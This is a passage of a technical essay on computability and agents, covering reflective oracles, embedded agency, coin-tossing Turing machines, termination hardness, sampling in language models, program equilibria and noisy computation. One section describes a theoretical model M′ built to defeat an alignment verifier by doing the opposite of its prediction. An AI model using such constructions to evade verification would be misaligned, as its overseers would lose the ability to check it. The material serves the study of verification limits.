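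Their solution is the set of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. It includes every computable strategy. It also includes the best strategies for players with beliefs about the set, because the oracle solves both problems that raised AIXI's level. If a program might never produce an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs. If two actions have the same value, the agent doesn't need to detect the tie, because either answer from the oracle is acceptable.

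Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. A program can number all possible questions and approximate the oracle in stages. At stage k, it proposes answers to the first k questions as multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, then runs the programs they ask about for k steps to check whether the answers break the rules. If no proposal extends the previous stage's answers, it revises those answers. Each stage has finitely many possible proposals, so the program revises it only finitely often. A reflective oracle of this kind can't decide the halting problem. If it could, a program could calculate the oracle's answer about the program itself and then do the opposite, with no randomness to prevent the contradiction.

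Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper hadn't fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They supply one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. If the players know the game and its payoffs, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the next round end up choosing heads about half the time.

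Earlier theorems seemed to rule this out. One of them requires that for every randomising strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions that the randomising strategy takes with at least some fixed probability. The reflective set contains an exception, a strategy that on turn t queries the oracle about what program number t would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy therefore eventually takes an action that this strategy would never take. Another theorem adds a tiny random amount to each payoff, so that exact ties almost never occur and rational players have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal.

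Players who don't know the game may never learn to play well. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Player 1 wins a round when both players choose the same side of a coin. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Player 2 always plays heads, so Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds. Player 2 could win two thirds by always playing tails. But each player started out almost certain that any departure from its routine would lead to zero reward forever, so neither tries anything else and learns that this belief is wrong.

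Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks a possible world at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, then picks again. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing within ε of its best response approaches 1, even in an unknown game. Their strategies are also limit computable.

All of these results assume that the players share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They consider it more natural for one agent to use the same oracle to predict both itself and its environment.

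### An agent inside its world

Like the Turing machine model, AIXI's formula lets the world affect the agent only through what the agent observes. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this assumption with Alexei, who plays a video game that he can affect only through the controller and that is simple enough for him to hold in his head. They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, and it can affect her by means other than her senses. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but there is no comparable theory of agents like Emmy.

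Demski and Garrabrant divide the missing theory into four connected problems:

- Decision theory: Emmy takes only one action, so she needs a way to reason about what the other actions would have led to.
- Embedded world-models: she must form useful beliefs about a world too large to fit in her head.
- Robust delegation: she may build a more capable successor and must ensure that it serves her goals.
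- Subsystem alignment: she must keep parts of herself from pursuing goals of their own.

An example from decision theory is an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own code and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise, it takes the 10. Given enough time to search, this agent takes the 5.

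The reason is Löb's theorem. Let A be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If A is provable, the agent will find the proof and take the 5. It gets 5, so the first half of A is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent's proof system can formalize this argument, so it can prove that A is true if A is provable. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove A, and the agent takes the 5. The reasoning is valid, but this kind of "if" is wrong for making a decision, because it doesn't describe what the agent would get by taking the 10.

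Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study joint AIXI, a version of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it is trying to predict, instead of as free choices from outside. Suppose the reward on each turn is a copy of the agent's action, 0 or 1. Despite this simple pattern, there is a sequence of actions for which joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the action. An adversary has to choose these actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would fail in practice. They also show that the predictor learns any deterministic world if one rescales its probabilities at each step to add up to 1.

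Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns the copying rule without this correction. This predictor can consider the hypothesis "each reward copies the action, and my own forecasts are right about the actions", which is too hard to compute for an ordinary universal predictor to consider. The predictor with the oracle can't do much worse than any hypothesis it considers, including this one. The result covers every computable rule about some of the bits in a sequence, including rules that give only probabilities. The expected sum of the squared errors is at most (K + C)(ln 2)/2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule.

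Agents that predict themselves may also behave differently towards others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) uses reflective oracles to define agents with beliefs about whole universes, including their own actions. Suppose two copies of such an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each would do better by defecting, whatever the other did, so defection is the rational choice in standard game theory. But an agent that expects its copy to choose as it does will cooperate, because both do better if they cooperate than if they defect. Agents that favour short programs tend to expect such similarities, since a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence about someone else's, and Meulemans and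 colleagues side with those who think it is.

Reflective oracles put the agent and its world on the same level of computability, but they don't make the agent smaller than its world. Wyeth and Hutter consider this the most serious limitation of AIXI's reflective version, which still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would try to improve itself. Other researchers have tried modelling the agent as just a group of bits on the world's tape, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can be useful. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also places a finite agent inside a universal world, and proves that the size of the agent's internal state space limits its capacity. Such an agent may be unable to store even one complete description of its world, whereas AIXI and its reflective versions start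 by assigning a weight to every possible one.

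## What changes when the machine makes random choices?

Most impossibility proofs use deterministic machines, whereas a language model usually picks its next word at random. Random choices can be useful. In matching pennies, for example, two players who can predict each other do best by tossing coins. Adding random choices to a Turing machine doesn't let it compute anything new, but it changes what it means for the machine to halt or to be safe.

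A probabilistic Turing machine is an ordinary Turing machine with a second tape that holds an endless list of coin tosses. The machine reads the next toss whenever its rules call for one. Once we fix the tosses, the rules determine every step, so we can treat the machine as a deterministic program with one extra input. The tosses are part of the machine's design, unlike errors such as a bit flipped by a stray particle.

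### Why coins don't help a machine compute more

De Leeuw, Moore and colleagues (1956), in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines*, asked whether coins let a machine do anything that a deterministic one can't. If the coin is fair, they don't. Suppose a coin-tossing machine M gives the right answer to some question with probability above 1/2. A deterministic program can find the answer as follows:

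1. Start with n = 1.
2. Run M for n steps on each of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of n tosses.
3. Give each sequence a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. For each answer, add up the weights of the sequences on which M has halted with that answer.
4. If some answer weighs more than 1/2, output it and stop. Otherwise, increase n by 1 and return to step 2.

In n steps M reads at most n tosses, so step 2 covers every possible run of M up to that point. As n grows, the weight of the right answer rises towards the probability that M gives it. This probability is above 1/2, so the weight eventually passes 1/2. The wrong answers together always weigh less than 1/2, even if M runs forever on some sequences of tosses.

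For example, suppose M outputs "yes" if its first head comes on toss 1 or toss 3, and "no" if it comes on toss 2. Counting one step per toss, "yes" weighs 1/2 after one toss. After two tosses, "yes" still weighs 1/2 and "no" weighs 1/4. After three, "yes" weighs 5/8, so the program outputs "yes".

The theorem's threshold of 1/2 can't be lowered for yes-or-no questions, since a machine that ignores the question and tosses a coin is right half the time. The theorem implies that any coin-tossing checker of an undecidable property is right at most half the time on some program.

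For a machine that prints a whole list, a much smaller probability is enough. Suppose a machine has one chance in a million of printing exactly the members of some infinite set, in any order. A deterministic program can then print the same set. On almost every sequence of tosses that leads to success, the chance of success given the tosses so far climbs towards 1, so some finite run of tosses raises it above 1/2. A programmer could write that run into a program that prints each item once the continuations that print it have a combined probability above 1/2. This program exists even if nobody knows which run to use.

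An endless sequence of fair tosses is, with probability 1, one that no program can produce, yet a machine can print it by copying the tosses from its second tape. This is consistent with the theorem because the machine prints a different sequence on each run, and the probability that it prints any particular one again is 0.

### Coins and the earlier proofs

Melo and colleagues' argument against verifiers needs a small change if the verifier can make random choices. Their model M′ runs the verifier V on M′'s own code and then does the opposite of what V predicts. Suppose V randomly returns "aligned" for M′ once in a thousand runs and "misaligned" the rest of the time. M′ then misbehaves once in a thousand runs, which makes it misaligned, so V is right about M′ 999 times out of 1,000, even though M′ was designed to make V wrong.

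To defeat V, M′ should instead add up the probabilities of the coin sequences that lead V to each verdict, stop when one verdict's total passes 1/2, and do the opposite of that verdict. If V were right about every model with probability above 1/2, it would be right about M′ with probability above 1/2. M′ would then find the right verdict and make it wrong, which is a contradiction.

Random choices matter more for the proof that every deterministic computable agent gets no reward in some computable world. That world simulates the agent and withholds the reward whenever the agent acts as predicted. If the agent tosses coins, the world can't predict its action, but it can estimate the probabilities. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions, with probabilities that a program can compute. Each turn, the world finds an action that the agent will take with probability at most 0.51, and gives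 a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the other. The agent now gets up to about half the available reward instead of none. A different agent that knew how this world worked could still get all of it.

### A coin with an uncomputable bias

The 1956 theorem also holds for a biased coin if a program can compute the bias to any precision, because the program can then compute the probability of each sequence of tosses. An uncomputable bias would change the result. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, and the nth binary digit of p is 1 if program number n halts and 0 if it doesn't. A machine could toss the coin many times, estimate p from the share of heads, and use the digits to tell which programs halt.

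Phillips, in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, describes a machine from the 1956 paper that estimates binary digits in this way. It uses the first 100 tosses for the first digit, the first 10,000 for the second, the first million for the third, and so on. The typical error shrinks by a factor of ten each time, while each digit is worth half the one before, so the later estimates are much more precise than they need to be.

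Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, so the bias of an ordinary bent coin could be too. For a machine to benefit from this, the bias would have to stay exactly constant and encode something worth knowing. Even then, finding its hundredth binary digit would take roughly 4¹⁰⁰ tosses, or about 10⁶⁰.

### How much do coins save?

The deterministic program that replaces M is extremely slow, because the number of possible toss sequences doubles with every toss. De Leeuw and colleagues warned that their results do not compare the speeds of the two kinds of machine. Researchers in derandomisation study how efficiently a deterministic program can do the same job without coin tosses.

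An OpenAI model proved in 2026 that L = BPL, which means that random choices don't extend what a machine can reliably decide when its working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also released a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes L = BPL as one of the great conjectures in this area short of P = BPP. P = BPP is the corresponding conjecture about time, that a deterministic machine can answer in polynomial time any question a randomized machine can reliably answer in polynomial time.

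An older theorem by Clemens Lautemann limits how much coins can help within polynomial time. Suppose a machine tosses m coins on an input of length n and gives the wrong answer with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. A mask is a string of m bits that says which tosses to reverse. Lautemann showed that, for all but very short inputs, the right answer is "yes" if and only if the following holds:

*There is* a list of m masks such that, *for all* sequences of m tosses, at least one mask in the list makes the machine output "yes" when applied to the sequence.

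If the right answer is "yes", a list of m random masks fails for a given sequence with probability at most 2⁻ⁿᵐ. There are only 2ᵐ sequences, so some list works for all of them. If the right answer is "no", each mask works for at most a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the sequences, so m masks can't cover them all once m × 2⁻ⁿ is below 1. The result has the same "there is, for all" form as statements at level Sigma-2, except that both steps range over finitely many cases.

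### Three meanings of "it will halt"

A program that tosses a fair coin until it gets a head doesn't halt on every sequence of tosses, because it would run forever if every toss came up tails. But the chance of n tails in a row is 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the program halts with probability 1. Its expected number of tosses is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2.

Suppose the program also wastes 2ᵏ steps after its kth tail. It still halts with probability 1, but its expected running time is infinite. It reaches the kth tail with probability 2⁻ᵏ and then spends 2ᵏ steps, which adds 1 to the expected time for every k.

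"It will halt" has one meaning for an ordinary program but at least three for a program that makes random choices, and these meanings belong to different levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination*, determined the levels for halting with probability 1 and for halting in finite expected time.

| Question | On one given input | On every input |
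|---|---|---|
| Does it halt on every sequence of tosses? | Sigma-1 | Pi-2 |
| Does it halt with probability 1? | Pi-2 | Pi-2 |
| Is its expected running time finite? | Sigma-2 | Pi-3 |

Determining whether a program halts on every sequence of coin tosses is no harder than determining whether an ordinary program halts, because a program that halts on every sequence must have a fixed time limit. If it had none, at least one result of the first toss, heads or tails, would allow arbitrarily long runs. Given that result, the same would be true of the second toss, and so on. Following these results forever would give a sequence on which the program never halts. One can therefore confirm that a program halts on every sequence by trying n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until all 2ⁿ sequences of n tosses lead to a halt within n steps.

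Halting with probability 1 is a Pi-2 question because it means that for every margin, however small, there is a time by which the program has halted with a probability within that margin of 1. To show that it can be as hard as any Pi-2 question, Kaminski and Katoen take an ordinary program Q and build a program that does the following:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and let i be the number of tails.
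2. Run Q on input number i.

Q has a positive chance of receiving any given input. If Q runs forever on input 3, for example, the new program has at least a 1/16 chance of never halting. The new program therefore halts with probability 1 if and only if Q halts on every input. For coin-tossing programs, asking about every input is no harder than asking about one, because a single program can sample all of Q's inputs.

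The result for finite expected time is stranger, because the new program has a finite expected time exactly when Q *fails* to halt on some input. The program runs Q on input 0, then on input 1, and so on, tossing a coin after each step and stopping at the first head. Whenever Q halts on an input, the program wastes 2ˣ steps, where x is the number of tosses so far. It gets that far with probability 2⁻ˣ, so each delay adds 1 to the expected time. If Q halts on every input, there are infinitely many possible delays and the expected time is infinite, but if Q never halts on some input, there are only finitely many and the expected time is finite.

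### How likely is harm?

When a machine tosses coins, a developer may accept a small chance of harm. Let hₙ be the probability that the machine has done harm within n steps. A program can compute hₙ exactly by trying all 2ⁿ sequences of n tosses. As n grows, hₙ never falls, and it approaches h, the probability that the machine ever does harm. A claim about h is therefore a claim about the whole infinite sequence of hₙ.

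| Claim | What it means | Level |
|---|---|---|
| h is more than q | There is a time n at which hₙ exceeds q | Sigma-1 |
| h is at most q | For all times n, hₙ is at most q | Pi-1 |
| h is strictly below q | There is a margin d such that, for all times n, hₙ is at most q − d | Sigma-2 |
| h is at least q | For all margins d, there is a time n at which hₙ exceeds q − d | Pi-2 |

"Never harms" is the case of "at most q" in which q is zero. If the machine can do harm, it does so after some finite number of tosses, n, and those tosses have probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is greater than zero. A machine with zero chance of harm therefore cannot do harm, whereas a machine that halts with probability 1 may still run forever on some infinite sequence of tosses.

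Accepting some risk doesn't make the question decidable. Kaminski and Katoen's method gives a version of the button machine that tosses one coin. The machine presses the button at once if the coin lands heads, and otherwise runs T and presses the button if T halts. The chance of a press is 1 if T halts and 1/2 if it doesn't, so the chance is at most 1/2 if and only if T never halts. No program can even estimate the chance to within 0.2 for every T.

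Deciding whether the chance of harm is strictly below q is harder. Suppose a machine chooses an input for Q at random, as before, runs Q on it, and does harm if Q halts. Its chance of harm is strictly below 1 if and only if Q runs forever on some input, which is a Sigma-2 question. If the machine first tosses a fair coin and can do harm only on heads, the same result holds for q = 1/2.

If a regulator required the chance of harm to be strictly below one in a million, no general search could confirm either compliance or a violation. If the rule were "at most one in a million", a long enough calculation would reveal any violation. The two rules are indistinguishable in practice, and a developer who can prove a slightly lower bound satisfies both.

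### Language models that sample their words

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The program turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …),

where T here is the temperature. It then draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-support agent that chooses between four actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

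| Action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for details | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.08% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Suppose a denial is the harmful action and the agent handles 100 customers with these same scores. The chance of at least one denial is about 86% at temperature 1 and about 8% at temperature 0.5. It is zero if the program always takes the highest-scoring action or samples from only the top three. Restricting the choices rules out one bad token, but a model that writes free text might express the same denial in other tokens.

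The "coin" in these systems is usually a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. Fixing the seed and everything else that affects the run makes the language model an ordinary deterministic program, so the impossibility proofs for such programs apply unchanged.

A guarantee that holds with probability 1 for real coin flips may fail for a pseudorandom generator. For example, a program that halts only after a thousand heads in a row will halt with probability 1 if the flips are real. But a generator with 100 bits of memory must repeat itself within 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so it may never produce such a run.

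A deployed agent can behave differently from one run to the next even with a fixed seed. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish token sampling from several other sources of variation. If a web page or database has changed since the last run, the agent receives a different input. If the server groups requests differently, rounding errors in the hardware's arithmetic can change the token scores. Only the sampling corresponds to the random bits on the second tape of a probabilistic Turing machine.

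### A guarantee that the answer will end

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) defines a "stochastic input-output AI" as two programs. One decides when the system has drawn enough random numbers, and the other turns those numbers and the input into an output. The definition also requires that, for any given margin, a program can calculate how many draws are enough to bring the probability that the system hasn't finished below that margin.

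This requirement avoids much of the difficulty that Kaminski and Katoen found. A program can try every sequence up to the calculated length and add up the weight of each output, because the longer sequences add very little. Suzuki and Wang prove that the probability of every output is therefore computable. If a judge function can recognise harmful outputs, the chance of harm on a given input is computable too. The claim that this chance is strictly below q then drops from Sigma-2 to Sigma-1, because a program can confirm it, when true, by refining the estimate until its upper limit is below q.

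Suzuki and Wang list language models as an example, since a model stops when it draws a special end token. But an end token alone doesn't guarantee that the model will stop. Suppose the chance of drawing it is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. The chance that the text never ends is then 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals 1/2. The guarantee does hold if the chance never falls below some known value above zero. If the chance is at least one in a thousand at each step, the probability that the text is unfinished after 10,000 tokens is at most about 0.00005. Developers can also impose a maximum length, which makes the model halt on every sequence.

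A quantity can be computable in principle but impractical to compute. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of 20 tokens, so nobody could add up their weights one by one.

Suzuki and Wang use their definition to prove a limit on how short a completely faithful explanation of a model can be. Suppose a program can calculate the model's output probabilities from the explanation. If the model gives the correct output y a probability Q, then the explanation plus about log₂(1/Q) further bits is enough to reconstruct y. The explanation and those bits together therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces y from the input. So if the correct outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation must be long. The limit also applies to deterministic systems, which are a special case of the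 definition.

### Asking the same question twice

Many programs now call a language model while they run. *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (Wang, 2026) models such a program as a stochastic-oracle Turing machine, which is a probabilistic Turing machine that sends questions to an "oracle" and receives answers drawn from a probability distribution. The distribution may depend on the input and the conversation so far. Despite its name, the oracle may be wrong. If the oracle is a language model, the whole system is one large probabilistic Turing machine, and the 1956 theorem applies to it.

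Wang compares an oracle that stores its first answer to each question with one that draws an independent answer every time. Suppose the oracle is right about a yes-or-no question with probability 0.6. If it stores its answers, asking again doesn't help, and the program remains 60% reliable. If it draws independent answers, the majority of 101 replies is right about 98% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers the oracle's chance of being right to 0.4, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Repetition amplifies whichever answer is more likely, as adding up weights does in the 1956 proof.

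Wang considers only systems that halt with probability 1. Checking this assumption for arbitrary programs is a Pi-2 problem, but a developer can make it true by limiting the number and length of the exchanges.

### Programs that simulate each other

A lone agent that maximises its expected reward does not need to make random choices. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) allows random policies but notes that its agent always has an optimal deterministic one. The expected reward of a random policy is an average over the deterministic policies it mixes, so at least one of them must do as well as the random policy. Random choices can become essential when there are other agents, as they were for the matching-pennies players with reflective oracles.

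Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each can read the other's code. A sensible rule might be to simulate the opponent and copy its move. If both programs follow this rule, neither ever acts, because the simulations never end, as in matching pennies.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this problem with a small random chance of stopping. Each program follows two steps:

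1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its action.

When two copies meet, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last. The expected number of programs run, including the original, is

ε + 2(1 − ε)ε + 3(1 − ε)²ε + … = 1/ε.

If ε is 0.05, the chain has 20 programs on average, or 19 nested simulations. The chance that it has more than 100 programs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The innermost program cooperates and every program above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

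Every level runs the same code with the same input, so a deterministic program that simulated its opponent at the top level would do so at every other level too. The coin lets identical programs behave differently, so one of them can end the chain. The 1956 theorem still holds, since an outside program could compute the result by adding up weights. But a player that used this method would have different code, and its opponent would respond to that code.

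An opponent can't gain by exploiting this program if ε is small. Suppose each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When ε is 0.05, the program cooperates with an opponent that always defects only 5% of the time, so that opponent's expected score is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 points, compared with 3 for cooperating. With these payoffs, no opponent can do better than cooperating as long as ε is at most 1/3.

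Alternatively, each program can cooperate if it can prove that its opponent will. By Löb's theorem, two such programs also cooperate. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will do, whereas a program can simulate the network without understanding it.

Oesterheld's method doesn't generally extend to three or more players. Suppose each of three programs cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each simulation can start two more, so the chain becomes a branching tree. The probability s that the tree is finite satisfies s = ε + (1 − ε)s², which gives s = ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below 1/2. With ε at 0.05, the programs halt only about 5% of the time. When ε is 1/2, they halt with probability 1, but the expected number of simulations is infinite. When ε is above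 1/2, the expected number is finite, but each program cooperates more than half the time whatever the others do.

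## What changes when the machine makes errors?

An error, such as a flipped bit, violates the machine's rules, unlike a coin toss that the program calls for. Some theorems show that even tiny errors stop a machine from running arbitrary programs, which makes questions about its long-run behaviour decidable. Others show that a well-designed machine can run any program despite constant errors. The two groups make different assumptions about where errors occur and how much room the machine has to repair them.

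### Copies and votes

Suppose each step of a computation has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, and one wrong step makes the result wrong. The chance that 100 steps all go right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Now suppose three independent copies of the machine carry out each step, and all continue from the result chosen by an error-free majority vote. A step goes wrong only if at least two copies fail, which has a probability of about 0.0003. The probability that 100 steps all go right is now about 0.97.

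The copies have to vote after every step. If they voted only at the end, each would have a 0.37 chance of being right, and the chance that at least two were right would be about 0.30, which is worse than using a single copy.

Three copies are not enough for long computations, since their chance of success falls to about 5% over 10,000 steps. Nine copies would have about a 99% chance of success over a million steps. The number of copies needed grows slowly with the length of the computation, but no fixed number is enough for every length.

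The perfect vote is an idealisation, because the unit that takes the vote can also make errors. Maass and Orponen point out in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1997) that if the unit producing the final output is unreliable, copying the other units can't make the output more reliable than that unit. Copying can therefore make the chance of error small, but not zero.

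### How noise erases a continuous memory

A physical system described by three numbers can imitate a Turing machine. The symbols to the left of the head become the decimal digits of a number x, starting with the nearest square, and the symbols to the right become the digits of y in the same way. The third number holds the machine's state. When the head moves, one of x and y gains a digit at the front and the other loses one. This takes little more than multiplying or dividing by 10. Predicting whether such a system will ever enter a given region can therefore be as hard as the halting problem.

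This method needs infinite precision. If noise shifts x and y by about a millionth at every step, it scrambles their digits from about the sixth place onwards. Only about six squares on each side of the machine's head are then reliable.

Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) prove in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* that noise can make a system's long-run statistics computable. The system's state is a point in a bounded region with finitely many dimensions. At each step, a computable rule f moves the point from x to f(x), and noise then moves it to a random place within a distance ε. For almost every ε, a program can compute the system's long-run statistics, such as the fraction of time it spends in each part of the region. Without noise, some computable systems, even one-dimensional ones, have long-run statistics that no program can compute.

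Noise makes the system's next few positions harder to predict but its long-run averages easier. Braverman and colleagues compare this to the weather. Forecasters may not know whether it will rain on Wednesday, but they can give a fairly accurate range of temperatures for a date next year.

They also estimate how much such a system can still compute. With noise of size ε, each coordinate has roughly 1/ε distinguishable positions, so noise of a millionth leaves about 20 bits of memory per coordinate. They conjecture that this memory determines how much noisy systems in general can compute. An ordinary computer resists noise well, but it would need unlimited storage to act as a full Turing machine. That would require infinitely many dimensions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

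### Is undecidability an artefact of exactness?

Blanc and Bournez (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, suggest that undecidability can be seen, somewhat informally, as "an artifact of the theory, that always assumes exactness". Their argument also applies to Turing machines. Suppose that before each step of a machine M, an adversary may rewrite any symbols more than n squares from the head. Only a finite stretch of tape is then reliable, so a program can decide whether the adversary could make M halt.

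M is robust if it halts without the adversary's help, or if there is some n for which the adversary can't make it halt. For a robust machine, we can find out whether it halts by alternating between two searches:

1. Run M and see whether it halts.
2. Try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, looking for an n at which the adversary can't make M halt.

One of the searches must succeed. The 010101 machine, for instance, has no halting state, so the second search succeeds immediately.

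However, no program can decide which machines are robust, because such a program would let us solve the halting problem. Every machine that halts is robust by definition, so if M isn't robust, it never halts. If M is robust, the two searches tell us whether it halts.

The definition also treats distant memory as unreliable, which describes digital computers poorly. A program that looks for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture must store longer and longer numbers. An adversary who could change the distant digits of those numbers might make the program halt by mistake, but a laptop can store the same digits for years without error.

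### Noisy neural networks

In a recurrent neural network, the units' outputs feed back into the network at the next step, which gives it a memory. In theory, such a network can simulate any Turing machine if its units hold exact real numbers. Maass and Orponen prove that almost any realistic noise in the units, however small, reduces the network to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. A finite automaton can check whether a string begins with 0, but not whether it contains as many 0s as 1s.

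If the noise can never move a unit by more than a small fixed amount, the network can keep its states further apart than the noise can carry them. Maass and Orponen show that for any finite automaton there is a network that imitates it perfectly, as long as the noise stays below some limit.

Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, has no such limit. Maass and Sontag (1999), in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, prove that a recurrent network with Gaussian noise can't even reliably recognise strings that begin with 0, because its answer for long strings can depend only on the last few symbols.

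The proof shows that the network gradually loses information about earlier input. For some number c above zero, each step acts as though, with probability c, the next state were drawn from a fixed distribution regardless of the current state. The chance that this hasn't happened within r steps is (1 − c)ʳ, so after r steps the first symbol can change the probability of any verdict by at most (1 − c)ʳ. To be right 90% of the time, the network would have to answer "begins with 0" with probability at least 0.9 for strings that begin with 0 and at most 0.1 for other strings, a difference of at least 0.8. If c is 0.01, the first symbol can't make that much difference after 23 steps.

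Forgetting can also be extremely slow. If the two values of a stored bit each lie ten standard deviations from the threshold between them, noise flips the bit only about once in 10²³ steps. The theorem concerns arbitrarily long strings, and a real network may never receive one long enough for the theorem to matter.

Maass and Sontag also show how to protect a feedforward network, which has no loops, against noise. If a designer multiplies all the weights by a large enough factor, the signals become so strong that noise rarely changes the result.

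### A Turing machine with a decaying tape

*Noisy Turing Machines* (Asarin and Collins, 2005) studies a Turing machine in which each symbol on the tape changes with probability ε before each step. The machine's state and rules are unaffected.

Short computations usually finish without an error. Suppose noise changes a given square in a given step with probability at most ε. A computation of τ steps uses at most τ squares, so the chance that noise changes any of them during the computation is at most τ²ε. For 1,000 steps and an ε of one in a hundred million, this bound is 1%.

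Errors can corrupt long computations, and for any fixed ε above zero the halting problem becomes decidable. Any symbol might turn up under the head, so we can ignore the tape and draw a map of the machine's states, with an arrow from one state to another if some symbol leads there. If every state has a route to a halting state, noise will sooner or later push the machine along one, so it halts with probability 1. If some states have no such route, a program can find them from the map. Asarin and Collins prove that a program can also compute, to any precision, the probability that the machine halts with a particular answer.

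If the button machine keeps T's code on a decaying tape and can reach a button press from every state, it will eventually press the button whether or not T halts. This may take a very long time. For a machine with ten states, two symbols and an error rate of one in a million, the proof guarantees only about a 10⁻⁶³ chance of a press in every ten steps.

Asarin and Collins also ask what happens as ε approaches zero. In that limit, noise can help a machine decide whether a Turing machine T halts, which no Turing machine can do, because the noise can serve as a clock. A head moving right along a blank tape travels for roughly 1/√ε steps before it meets a symbol that noise has changed. Meanwhile, the machine runs T on three tapes that correct one another by majority vote. It outputs "halts" if T halts before the clock stops, and "doesn't halt" otherwise.

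For every T, the probability that this answer is right approaches 1 as ε approaches 0. But at any fixed noise level, the machine is likely to be wrong about some programs. If ε is 10⁻¹², the clock runs for about a million steps, so the machine will probably misjudge a program that halts after a billion steps. Asarin and Collins show that noisy machines can answer exactly the Delta-2 questions in this way, which are those an ordinary program can answer by making an endless series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer.

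### A Turing machine that survives errors

In *A reliable Turing machine*, Çapuni and Gács (2021) construct a universal machine that keeps working despite a constant error rate. A faulty step can put the machine in the wrong state, write the wrong symbol on the scanned square, or move the head the wrong way. They assume that for any particular k steps, the probability that all of them are faulty is at most εᵏ, which includes the case where each step fails independently with probability ε.

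Çapuni and Gács assume that symbols never change unless the head is scanning them, because a single head can repair only a fixed number of squares per step. If every square could decay, the number of new errors per step would grow with the amount of tape in use. *On the Turing Away* (2010) gives the example of data in a distant galaxy, which would be random by the time the head arrived to read it.

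The restriction doesn't make the problem easy, because a run of faults can leave the head in the middle of a long stretch of misleading symbols. The machine protects itself as follows:

1. It uses a block of squares to represent each square of a second, simulated machine.
2. For each step of the simulated machine, it works out the result three times, stores the three results separately, and changes the block's data only after a majority vote.
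3. Its head often zigzags over short distances to check that the blocks are in order, and starts repairs if they aren't.

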